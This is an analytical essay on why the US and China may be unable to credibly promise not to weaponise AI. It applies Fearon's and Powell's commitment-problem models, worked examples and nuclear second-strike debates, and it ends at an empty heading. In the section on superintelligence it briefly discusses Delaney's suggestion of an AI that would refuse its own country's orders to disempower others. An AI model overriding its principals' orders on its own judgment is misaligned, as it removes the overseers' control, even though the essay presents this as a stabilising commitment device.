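# Commitment problems between the United States and China over weaponising AI

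## What a commitment problem is and why AI raises one

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, and each plans its defence largely with the other in mind. Either could use AI, or technology developed with it, to attack, disarm or coerce the other, and both would be safer if neither did. Suppose that one of them is about to gain a large lead in *advanced AI* (here, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work) and announces that it will never use that lead against the other. The announcement may be sincere, but the other government still has to decide what to do now, while it has options. The right decision depends on how a far stronger rival will behave years later, so the government needs a reason to believe the promise.

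Political scientists say two sides face a *commitment problem* when both would gain from a deal but know that one of them will later have reason to break it. Suppose a firm and an employee would both gain if the firm paid for her professional training and she then stayed for three years at her present salary. Once she is qualified, other employers will offer her much more, and she will have good reason to leave or demand a rise. The firm can foresee this, so it will not pay on her word alone, and she loses the training even if she is honest. The usual solution is a contract that makes her repay the fees if she leaves early. Her promise is then *credible*, meaning that the other side expects her to keep it, either because keeping it will serve her interest or because breaking it will be impossible.

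The contract works because a court can enforce it, but no court can enforce an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning only that no authority enforces agreements between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) illustrates the problem with two gunslingers in a town that has no effective sheriff. Each would most like to kill the other safely by stealth, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Both would therefore prefer agreeing to leave each other alone over a gunfight, but neither can convincingly promise to keep the agreement. Expecting to live alongside each other for a long time doesn't solve this. People who deal with each other often tend to keep their word because cheating now loses them cooperation later, but a dead gunslinger cannot punish his killer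 by withdrawing cooperation. The same difficulty arises with AI if a state fears that its rival could gain a lead so large that the state could never hit back.

### Why rational states fight at all

Anarchy is not enough to explain war. War destroys lives and wealth, and both sides know this beforehand. They could agree to the eventual settlement without fighting. Take two evenly matched states that dispute a territory worth 100, where fighting would destroy a fifth of its value. Each can expect 40 from a war, so any division that gives each of them more than 40 leaves both better off than fighting. If one state is stronger, the acceptable divisions shift in its favour, but they still exist. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, compares this to a pie that fighting shrinks, so some division of the larger pie would have given each side more than it can expect from the smaller one.

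Fearon asks what stops rational governments from finding such a bargain. Leaders may be irrational, or may benefit from a war while others suffer the harm. Fearon thinks these causes are important but sets them aside and treats each state as a single rational actor. He finds two convincing explanations for why such states might still fail to reach a bargain.

One cause of war is private information combined with a reason to lie. Governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and they can often get a better deal by exaggerating or concealing them. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese war of 1904. Russian leaders refused serious concessions because they thought Japan too weak to dare attack. The Japanese rated their chances higher because they had better intelligence and knew how much their own army had improved. But they could not persuade the Russians,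 who had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. A government that knows how good its unreleased AI models are is in a similar position.

The other answer is a commitment problem, which can arise even when the two sides agree entirely about the facts. Before 1914 Russia was growing stronger, and leaders in Vienna and Berlin feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans, where a pro-Slav policy could threaten the Austro-Hungarian Empire from within. Russia might well have wished to promise moderation to avoid being attacked while it was still relatively weak. But once Russia had grown stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a more aggressive policy, so Russia would have been tempted to pursue one. In Fearon's view the deal was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He argues that this logic made Berlin more willing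 to risk a world war, not that it produced the war by itself.

Fearon also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, such as which prince gets a throne, but finds them a less persuasive explanation for war. Powell goes further and treats these disputes as commitment problems too, because bargains that both sides prefer to war still exist, but neither side can bind itself to them.

Better information may not reduce the danger. In Powell's reading of the 1930s, British leaders began the decade unsure how much Hitler wanted, and offered concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As their uncertainty fell, they concluded that they faced an opponent they would rather fight than accommodate. By the same reasoning, a Chinese government that learned exactly how far ahead an American laboratory was, and what the lead would be worth, might become calmer or more inclined to act, depending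 on what it learned.

### Present intentions and future incentives

People who ask whether a rival state can be trusted usually want to know what it intends now. This question belongs to the information problem, because the doubt would disappear if a peaceful state could somehow let others verify its intentions.

The inspection would not remove a commitment problem. In Fearon's account, the two states understand each other's motives perfectly, neither is insatiably greedy, and both want to avoid a war. They distrust each other because their situation will give one of them an incentive to break the deal. That incentive comes from a *power shift*, a change over time in what each side would gain from fighting, and so in what each can demand in peace.

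*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this to a United States that might acquire very powerful AI well before anyone else, and separates two difficulties. The first is a power shift, which may leave assurances given today with very little weight. If AI brings enormous economic growth, a financial penalty that looks ruinous now could become trivial, and a country's good behaviour while other powers can still constrain it may be little evidence of how it would behave once they cannot. The second is a type shift, a change in the country's intentions. Presidents leave office, and the people who remain may change their minds, perhaps because dominance has come within reach. Chinese leaders could therefore believe everything an American president says and still have two reasons to worry. The United States would have the same reasons to worry about China, although China has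 no fixed timetable for changing leaders.

The distinction matters because the proposed remedies serve different purposes. *Cheap talk* means friendly statements that require no sacrifice, so a state with bad intentions can make them as easily as one with good intentions. A *costly signal* is an act that shows intentions or changes incentives, either because it requires a sacrifice or because it makes breaking a promise damaging to the state that made it. *Verification* means checking whether the other side is keeping an agreement. It can reveal cheating but does not punish it. Patell and Guest want the United States to demonstrate *restraint*, a decision not to threaten a rival's survival even if advanced AI would allow it. Under another proposal, *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), which does not depend on trust, rivals would respond to any bid for AI dominance with sabotage.

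### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A state that does not believe the promise may act before the power shift happens. A *preventive attack* is war or sabotage begun now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, such as wrecking a half-built data centre years before its models could matter. A *pre-emptive attack* is one made in the belief that a rival is about to attack, such as firing missiles because the other side seems about to fire its own.

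Fearon considers preventive motives historically the more common and important of the two. In his account, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. An American lead in AI would alarm China's leaders if they foresaw a decade of concessions over Taiwan or trade that they could not refuse, even if they never expected American troops in Beijing. Powell traces both kinds of attack to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power, and many people expect AI to bring rapid change.

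Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher writing in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, says the attack could target laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves or the people who build them, using missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage or assassination. The leader in AI might also be the one to strike. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of preventive war low in absolute terms, but think a state is relatively more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly what this account calls advanced AI) than to prevent such a monopoly. If they are right, a laggard needs two assurances from the leader, that it will not exploit its lead and that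 it will not use force to stop others from catching up.

### What a lead in AI might put at risk

*Weaponising AI* includes using it for cyber attack, where AI finds and exploits flaws in the software that runs power grids or military networks, and for autonomous forces, such as drones that choose and engage targets without an operator. AI can also serve intelligence, by combing satellite images and intercepted signals for hidden submarines or missile launchers, and it can speed up research on weapons that need not contain any AI themselves. Mueller's summary of what enthusiasts for AGI expect is wider still: attacks that no other state could defend against, shields that would stop even a large nuclear strike, tools for manipulating a rival's politics, and economic growth fast enough to change the international distribution of power. That growth could pay for many more weapons. Because one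 general-purpose model could help with most of this and also do a company's accounts, a promise not to weaponise AI is much vaguer than a promise not to build a particular missile.

For two nuclear powers, the most frightening item on these lists is anything that threatens the *secure second strike*, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an enemy's first strike. Fearon, in his own chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, uses North Korea to show why this ability matters. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 per cent of America's, and its economy is tiny compared with either. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now it can deter an invasion by itself, provided that some of its weapons would survive a first strike, because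 it can destroy cities without first defeating an army. American superiority in warheads, tanks and money does not change this. A state that keeps its second strike can therefore fall far behind in AI and still be very dangerous to attack. If a rival broke its promise, the state would lose influence and wealth but would probably survive.

A *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position, would remove that floor. Patell and Guest, who define the term similarly, use the word "trampling" for the extreme case, in which the holder undermines another country's survival. The lead's permanence matters as much as its size because states usually hold one another to their promises by remembering who broke earlier ones, and an injured state that can never recover cannot act on that memory. Whether AI could give anyone such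 an advantage is seriously disputed, and Patell and Guest themselves call the necessary capabilities speculative.

The commitment problem arises even before that dispute is settled, because governments act on what they expect. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, describe an all-out race as driven by the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Mueller argues in his earlier paper that leaders' beliefs about the technology affect stability more than its actual rate of progress. In China, the armed forces' newspaper, *PLA Daily*, gave a full page in January 2025 to an article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofen on the warfare that AGI might bring. *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2026) treats the article as neglected evidence of how China's military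 thinks.

### Company models as state power

Private companies build the leading American models, but Patell and Guest give three reasons why this would not reassure a rival. The US government can buy what the companies make, and in 2025 the Pentagon announced awards worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government and the companies may also work more closely together in future. Even if they stay apart, foreign governments may believe otherwise.

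There is good evidence for that last point. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google-owned DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. It had no military use, and DeepMind is based in London. In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 dissertation, Xiao examined more than 11,000 Chinese military publications from around that time. Using the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without an event and compares that with what did happen, Xiao found that AlphaGo's release set off a marked increase in the Chinese military's publications on AI. The texts indicated that military writers took DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American AI power. Lawfare, an American website on national security and law, likewise called AlphaGo a high-profile demonstration of the sophistication of US AI.

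Washington has similar reasons not to rely on the legal status of Chinese firms. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed 338 suppliers of AI-related goods and services to the Chinese military. Close to three-quarters reported no state ownership, and these suppliers won 764 contracts, more than either of the other two categories. Johnson (2025) describes a division of labour in which the Chinese state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance are expected to turn breakthroughs into products at scale.

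So each government has reason to count the other's companies as part of its strength, and a promise that bound only ministries and armed forces would leave out the organisations that do most of the AI work. It is less clear that either government could make its companies comply. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and wield an AGI developed by an American laboratory. That doubt might make an American lead look less threatening to them, but it would also make American promises about how the AGI would be used less credible.

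## How a shift in power defeats a promise

Fearon showed with a short calculation why a declining state might attack even when it believes its rival's promise is sincere. The full calculation follows, because much of the disagreement about AI and war is about the size of particular numbers in it.

### The calculation

A rising state and a declining state divide something valuable every year, such as territory or influence over a region. The whole is worth 1 a year. If they fought now, the rising state would win with probability p₁, but from next year on it would win with a higher probability, p₂. The winner takes everything from then on, and fighting leaves the declining state worse off by c, whether it wins or loses. Both states value a benefit next year at d times the same benefit today, where d, the discount factor, is slightly less than 1. With d = 0.9, receiving the whole every year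 forever is worth 1/(1 − d) = 10.

Each year the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. One can solve such a game by starting with next year and working backwards.

By next year the declining state's chance of winning will have fallen to 1 − p₂, so a war would be worth (1 − p₂)/(1 − d) − c to it. The rising state will offer just enough to match that, because nobody can make it offer more. If that value is negative, the rising state can take everything.

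This year the rising state is still weak and would pay a lot to avoid a war. It can hand over the whole of this year's good, worth 1. It would also like to promise generous shares in later years, but both states know that it will have no reason to deliver them. The declining state therefore fights now if

(1 − p₁)/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × max(0, (1 − p₂)/(1 − d) − c)

The left side is the value of fighting now. The right side is the most that peace can offer: all of this year's good, plus the discounted value of whatever the declining state could still extract next year. If c is small enough that the declining state could still gain something by fighting next year, the inequality simplifies to Fearon's own condition:

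d·p₂ − p₁ > c(1 − d)²

Roughly, the declining state attacks when its loss of power is large compared with the cost of war.

If p₁ = 0.4, p₂ = 0.8 and d = 0.9, the declining state now has a 60 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 10, so war now is worth 6 − c. Next year its chance falls to 20 per cent, so war would be worth only 2 − c.

| Cost of war to the declining state | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer | Better choice |
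|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.9 | Fight |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Fight |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | Accept peace |

So the declining state fights unless war would cost it more than 5, which is half the present value of everything at stake. (Fearon's short condition works here only while c is 2 or less. Beyond that it would imply that the declining state demands a negative share next year, and it gives an absurd threshold of 32.)

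Some deals would leave both states better off than war. If war costs the declining state 1, a permanent split of 55 to 45 in its favour would give it 5.5, compared with 5 from a war now. The rising state would get 4.5, compared with less than 4. But the split would not last, because next year the rising state could demand 90 per cent, and the declining state would be no better off fighting than accepting the remaining 10 per cent.

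### No mistake and no malice

Neither state has made an error, and both know p₁, p₂ and c. Fearon uses this case to correct the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who argued that states are very unlikely to fight when they agree about their relative power. Here agreement contributes to war, because a declining state that doubted the coming shift would have less reason to attack.

The rising state does not want a war either. In the example with c = 1, it could expect 8.1 from a peaceful transition and less than 4 from fighting now. For its promise to fail, it only has to prefer a larger share to a smaller one, as almost every government does. Fearon illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States. But less competition among oil sellers would have raised prices, and American leaders could predict that without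 knowing anything about Saddam Hussein's intentions. Similarly, a moderate American government with a commanding lead in AI would probably drive a harder bargain over trade and technology than it can now.

The declining state also has a commitment problem. If China could bind itself to fight in ten years rather than accept worse terms, a stronger United States would gain nothing by demanding them, and China would have no need to attack today. But when the time came, China would do better to give way than to fight, and American leaders know this.

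### Why speed matters

The rising state in the example cannot secure peace because it can hand over only one year's good before the balance changes. If its chance of winning instead rises from 0.4 to 0.8 over eight years, by five percentage points a year, peace is possible with the cost of war still at 1. The rising state gives the declining state 95 per cent of the good in the first year, 90 per cent in the second, and so on down to 60 per cent in the eighth, then 10 per cent a year after that. In each year the declining state does as well by accepting as by fighting. If the same change takes only four years, the declining state needs 1.4 in the first year to accept peace, but the rising state has at most 1 to give.

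Whether the United States can compensate China for a shift in power depends on how fast the shift happens as well as how large it is. If an American lead in AI took a decade to become military power, there would be time for many rounds of concessions. If AI systems improved themselves and produced the same shift within months, the United States might be willing to concede just as much but unable to deliver enough of it in time. Fearon suspects that military power would change more slowly than the software. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he points out that even a brilliant design for drone swarms needs factories, production processes and thousands of decisions by a military organisation before it can win a battle.

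Patience makes the problem worse, even though a long future together is often thought to encourage cooperation. If both states in the original example valued next year half as much as this year, the declining state would accept peace as long as war had any cost. It fights when d is 0.9 because it gives more weight to all the bad years to come.

Powell generalised the result to any two parties who divide a stream of benefits, cannot bind themselves to future divisions, and can each use force to secure a share, though doing so destroys some of the total. Bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the *bargaining surplus*, the amount the parties save by not fighting. Powell finds this in models of coups, civil wars and wars between states.

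In his version of the preventive war, fighting destroys a fraction of the good, and the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps everything saved by avoiding war. Even with this arrangement, the most favourable one for the declining state, a large enough shift in power causes war. If war destroys a fifth of the good, very patient states fight only when the rising state's chance of winning jumps by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys a third, the jump must exceed 50 points, and if it destroys half, no jump is large enough. These thresholds matter for the United States and China because two nuclear-armed states have reason to expect a war between them to destroy a very large share of the good.

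### The leader's promise and the follower's

So far only the rising state's promise has failed. If that state leads in AI, the natural remedy is to slow down or share. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to give away some of its new strength, since this may prevent an attack. European powers had a similar practice, known as compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too. With AI, the leader might limit its data centres or give the follower access to its models.

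But then the follower becomes the rising state. It may say that it wants only to catch up and will never weaponise AI, but the leader has to consider what the follower will do once it has caught up. If the earlier numbers are reversed, the leader would win a war with probability 0.8 today and 0.4 after the follower has caught up. War now is worth 8 − c to the leader. It fights unless war costs more than 7, whereas a cost of 5 deterred the declining state in the original example. The leader is harder to deter because it has a better chance of winning, which fits Burdette and Demelash's judgement about AGI monopolies.

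The follower also has trouble promising not to strike first. Suppose two states have a single dispute over a good worth 1, and each loses 0.1 if they go to war, whoever wins. State A would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked first, but only 0.4 if State B did. A can therefore expect 0.6 from attacking and will not settle for less. B would win with probability 0.6 if it attacked first, so it will not settle for less than 0.5. These minimum shares add up to 1.1, so no division of the good satisfies both states. As Powell observes, a state that decides to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first, so the decision itself shifts power.

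Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. He thinks it more often narrows the range of workable deals, which makes other obstacles harder to overcome. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, he does not find them reasoning that one side would want to attack whatever settlement they reached. For AI, the advantage could be considerable. A cyberattack on a data centre works best before the defenders know about the flaw it uses, and a follower might fear that the leader's next model would find and close every such flaw. The follower's promise not to attack would be least believable just before that model was ready.

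### Chips, Taiwan and other sources of power

In the calculation above, the balance of power changes by itself. But states often bargain over things that change it, and a state that concedes them is weaker in the next negotiation. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. This led to the Winter War, which both sides clearly wanted to avoid.

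Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that states can sometimes bargain successfully over sources of power. In his model, two states divide territory, and the more territory a state holds, the more likely it is to win a war. If its chances change smoothly as territory changes hands, there is no war. One state makes a long series of demands, each too small to be worth fighting over, and the other gives way. Strategists call this salami tactics.

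Each demand can be very small. Suppose a state's chance of winning equals the share of territory it holds, and keep d at 0.9 and the cost of war at 1. The state making the demands can then take one per cent of the territory each year. If territory had no effect on power, it could take ten per cent at once, but then no more. Fear of future demands therefore makes a state more stubborn, but not enough to fight over one per cent. Starting from an even split, the other state would still lose all its territory after about fifty years.

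War becomes possible when a small concession causes a sudden jump in power, as when an army gains a mountain pass or the far bank of a river. One state must also be dissatisfied, meaning that it would rather fight than live with the present division. Powell adds that the jump may have to be large. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, and the state making the concession can set its terms, the jump has to exceed 25 percentage points.

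Advanced chips fit the smooth case fairly well, because a government can release or withhold them a batch at a time. Companies need them in very large numbers to train and run AI models, and Washington has restricted sales of the best ones to China since 2022. The seller can stop selling if the buyer breaks a promise, so it keeps some influence, which a country that has surrendered a mountain pass does not. But the buyer can keep and copy a model it has already trained. If some quantity of chips were enough to train a model that could take over AI research, the last batch before that point would be worth far more than the earlier ones, and both governments would have reason to treat that batch like the river bank. Neither government knows where that point is, or whether it exists.

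Taiwan is harder to divide. Beijing claims the island, and Taiwanese factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, including those used to train the leading American models. If a settlement gave Beijing control of Taiwan and Beijing promised to keep supplying American companies on the old terms, Washington would have little reason to trust the promise, because Beijing would then control chips that Washington needed and could restrict them in the next dispute. Beijing has a similar reason to doubt an American promise to keep Taiwanese chips flowing to China, as long as Washington can influence where those chips go.

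This danger is easy to exaggerate, because China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race, and the factories rely on imported machines and might not survive an invasion. The more certain danger is that the two kinds of power shift would reinforce each other. In his 2025 chapter, Fearon says AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Better AI would then make it easier for China to seize the chips it needs to improve its AI further. Fearon also thinks the United States and its partners could protect their missiles by hiding and moving them, much as states protect nuclear weapons, though this would take time.

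### Superintelligence as an extreme power shift

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's argument to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability. If one country alone developed ASI, Delaney puts its chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage at over 50 per cent. It might outgrow the rest of the world economically, build weapons that nobody could counter, or undermine its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It would then have no reason except goodwill to keep its earlier treaties.

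Delaney concludes that rivals could have a strong self-interested case for preventive war (which the essay calls pre-emptive war). But if a country could somehow guarantee that it would share the wealth from ASI and not trample anyone, its rivals would much rather accept its having ASI than risk a nuclear war.

In the calculation, a decisive strategic advantage means that p₂ equals 1. Replacing the original example's 0.8 with 1 does not change when the declining state fights, and the threshold is still a war cost of 5. At that cost, the state would already have had nothing to gain by resisting a rival with an 80 per cent chance of victory. So a promise can fail even when the rival would gain far less than world domination. To argue that a promise would hold, someone who thinks a decisive strategic advantage is impossible still has to show that the shift would be slow or small, or that war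 would be very costly.

Two readers who replied to the essay dispute the size of the shift. One, who had spent some time investigating the question, puts the chance of a decisive strategic advantage below 10 per cent, mainly because reliably eliminating a rival's nuclear forces would be hard. The other expects even ASI to appear mostly as a harmless commercial product whose military uses grow gradually. Rival governments would then see it as they saw the spread of computers, not the arrival of nuclear weapons. If the second reader is right, the shift might be slow enough for bargaining to keep up, or governments might not notice it in time to act.

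Delaney suggests two kinds of remedy. The first is greater transparency, which would probably help but could also alarm a rival. The second, which Delaney finds more promising, is to give countries ways to commit themselves, such as much better lie detection for leaders who sign treaties, or an ASI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. Lie detection seems the weaker idea, because the declining state in Fearon's model already knows what its rival intends. An AI that refused such orders would address the commitment problem by limiting what the leader could do later, but only if rivals could check that nobody had retrained it.

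### How far the assumptions can be trusted

The model treats each state as a single decision-maker. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes this as somewhat accurate for China but less so for the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions about AI. The paper argues that the simplification is still reasonable in some cases, because Washington would probably take more control if China began sabotaging American projects.

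Dropping the assumption doesn't necessarily make peace easier. Powell describes a government that will probably keep power if it wins a war but may lose power if it settles. Suppose the ruling faction gets 80 per cent of the country's resources in office and 20 per cent out of office. It has an even chance of staying in power after a settlement and a 90 per cent chance after a victory. If the country would win with probability 0.7, and war destroys a tenth of the prize, the faction expects about 0.47 of the prize from fighting. The best settlement the other country would accept gives the faction about 0.37. The faction therefore chooses war, even though its country would do better to settle. Its domestic opponents could prevent the war by promising the faction a larger share of resources once they took office, but they can't make that promise credible either.

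The jump in power needed to cause an attack depends heavily on which state makes the offers. In Fearon's version, the rising state sets the terms and captures all the savings from peace. If war costs 1, as in the original example, a jump of only six percentage points in a single year is enough to cause an attack. In Powell's version, the declining state sets the terms. If war destroys a tenth of the good and the other numbers stay the same, the jump has to be about seventeen points. Real negotiations lie somewhere between the two, so neither model gives an exact threshold for AI. Both are much more reliable on the direction of the effects than on the numbers.

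The model also assumes that both states know p₂, but nobody knows it for AI. If the two governments expect different values, they may disagree about whether any compensation is needed.

The model's least realistic assumption is that war is a single lottery in which the winner takes everything forever. Neither the United States nor China could expect to eliminate the other, and an attack on data centres would at most buy time. With a war cost of 1, the declining state could claim half the good each year under the old balance and a tenth under the new one. Each year of delay is therefore worth 0.4 to it, before discounting, and sabotage makes sense only if it costs less than the delay is worth. A limited attack is less valuable than the model's war but may also cost much less, so it isn't clear that dropping the assumption makes some kind of attack less likely.

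The basic model leaves out the expense of keeping the peace. Powell quotes a 1953 letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in which President Eisenhower wrote that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but that the expense of doing so indefinitely might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell shows that, even without a shift in power, a state may rationally attack when it expects permanent deterrence to be a greater burden than removing the threat. If staying level in an AI race required enormous military spending every year, the race could create this motive even if neither side ever pulled ahead.

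A more general objection is that none of this predicts particular wars. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. In this view, explaining why one crisis led to war and another did not is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon anticipated part of this criticism, noting that anarchy is always present and so can't explain why states fight in one year and not in another. The explanation has to come from things that vary, such as the size of the power shift and the cost of war relative to the stakes.

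## How far AI could change the balance between two nuclear powers

The worked example assumed that the rising state's chance of winning jumps from 0.4 to 0.8. Nobody has a comparable figure for the United States and China, and specialists disagree about whether AI could shift the balance between two nuclear-armed states that far. They disagree mostly about whether AI could remove a state's secure second strike, its ability to retaliate after being attacked. If China could still destroy American cities after the United States had used every weapon AI had helped it build, that threat would limit what Washington could demand, however rich or well armed it became. There might be no limit to those demands if AI took away China's ability to retaliate.

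### Routes to a decisive advantage

In a 2026 interview with the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways a state might defeat a rival's second strike. The attacker could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a *splendid first strike*. It could disable the command systems that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could shoot down any missiles the rival still launched.

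The main difficulty in destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons is finding them. Missile silos stay in one place, but China and Russia also keep missiles on large trucks that drive between hiding places, and submarines can stay underwater for months. AI could help by picking out faint traces in more satellite images, sonar recordings and intercepted signals than human analysts have time to study. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) warn in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that a combination of new technologies could allow continuous tracking of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, which would weaken deterrence and encourage an arms race. A splendid first strike, though, would require the attacker to locate all of them at the same moment, destroy them almost simultaneously, and be right that it had missed none. Missing a single submarine could leave the other side with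 as many as 200 warheads.

An attack on command systems would most plausibly be a cyberattack, and Winter-Levy finds AI's effect hardest to judge here. The attacker would have to get into some of the world's best-protected networks undetected and cut several independent lines of communication at once. Even then, cutting off the leadership might not prevent a launch. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and Soviet engineers designed a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if the country's leaders were dead. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack might at least delay the response, giving the attacker more time to hunt for weapons.

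A missile shield would have to track hundreds of missiles travelling at about twenty times the speed of sound, tell the warheads from the decoys, and hit all the warheads in less than half an hour. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but could not stop Russia's. AI might improve the tracking and the interceptors, but a shield would be decisive only if stopping an additional missile also became cheaper than building one.

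*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also considers weapons that do not yet exist, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. It distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at that state's mercy. A new weapon would have to defeat rivals' second strike to give its owner a strategic monopoly.

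They also expect AI to change the sources of economic power. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country's output will depend less on its population and more on how many AI chips it has and how capable its models are. The resulting growth could be enormous, but it would give a country a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it paid for something that nuclear weapons could not deter. So far wealth has not been enough even against North Korea, although Winter-Levy puts the combined economic output of the United States and South Korea at about a thousand times the North's.

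### Why Fearon expects deterrence to survive

*One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, makes the fullest case against a decisive advantage. The "nuclear revolution" is the change that came when states could devastate an enemy's cities without first defeating its army.

Fearon argues that if one assumes AGI could have any power the laws of physics allow, every threat becomes possible and no policy can help. Racing to build it first would also make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. He compares arguing from that assumption to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence would struggle to do.

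His main example is a disarming strike, in which thousands of steps would have to go right, from the sensors to the missiles to the people or machines connecting them. If there were 1,000 steps, each worked 99.9 per cent of the time and none had a backup, the plan would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. An attacker could add backups, and AI might make every part more reliable, so the true figure could be higher, but the attacker could not know what it was. A system that manages air traffic can learn from millions of real flights, whereas nobody can rehearse a strike on another country's nuclear forces, and a simulation contains only what the attacker already knows or assumes. Lalwani asks her listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to believe this firmly enough to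 order hundreds of nuclear launches.

The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. Decoys add false targets. Even a superintelligence could not predict a route that a commander chooses by tossing a coin in private, at least until the order goes out. An *air gap*, which physically disconnects a computer from outside networks, removes the most obvious path for a cyberattack. Fearon suspects that strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes could protect the radio links that are still needed. Many countermeasures need little technology. Lalwani and Winter-Levy mention netting over roads, dummy launchers and faster trucks, all of which a country far behind in AI could afford.

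Even a perfect missile shield would not stop every nuclear attack, because a country can deliver warheads without missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, and Fearon thinks worry about American missile defences contributed to this. He doubts that anything short of near-universal mind control could guarantee that a determined nuclear power had no way to retaliate.

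Winter-Levy points out that these countermeasures carry risks, because launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and a government worried about losing contact with its forces may let lower-ranking officers decide to launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz concludes that states confident in their second strike have less reason to use AI dangerously in their nuclear systems, for instance by letting software take over early warning. Deterrence could therefore survive even as the risk of an accidental war rises.

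### Problems that more computing may not solve

*Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a 2023 book by the RAND researcher Edward Geist, supplies part of the technical basis for Fearon's argument. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) reviews the book and explains why Geist thinks computers cannot be relied on to remove uncertainty in war.

One reason is that the data may be wrong, by accident or because the enemy planted it. An analyst then needs a theory of which reports to ignore. Collecting more reports of the same doubtful quality won't provide that theory, and if the theory is wrong, processing the data faster won't correct the mistake.

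The other reason is computational. Suppose that sensors detect 50 moving objects, each either a missile launcher or a decoy. There are about a quadrillion ways to sort them, and every extra object doubles the number. A good program does not check the possibilities one by one, but for some problems computer scientists know of no method that avoids this kind of growth in computing time. Geist argues that combining data from many sensors into a complete and accurate picture of a battlefield is one of these problems, which means the calculation could take far longer than a commander can wait.

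Lin, who admires the book, sees two possible ways around this. First, the mathematical result concerns the worst case, and the situations commanders meet may be easier. But the defender decides how to hide its weapons and has every reason to create the hard cases. Second, computers can often find a nearly optimal answer with far less work than the best one requires. But a nearly optimal answer would leave some launchers undamaged, which would defeat a plan to disarm the enemy completely, though it might satisfy an attacker who only wanted to limit the damage it suffered. Winter-Levy is not sure the problem would be impossible for extremely advanced AI, and calls it very hard instead.

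Geist thinks AI would be most useful to the side hiding its forces, because that side knows its own forces and can test its countermeasures on them. A large American lead in AI might still leave China at a disadvantage, but China could make its forces much harder to find without matching American AI.

### How a large lead might still break deterrence

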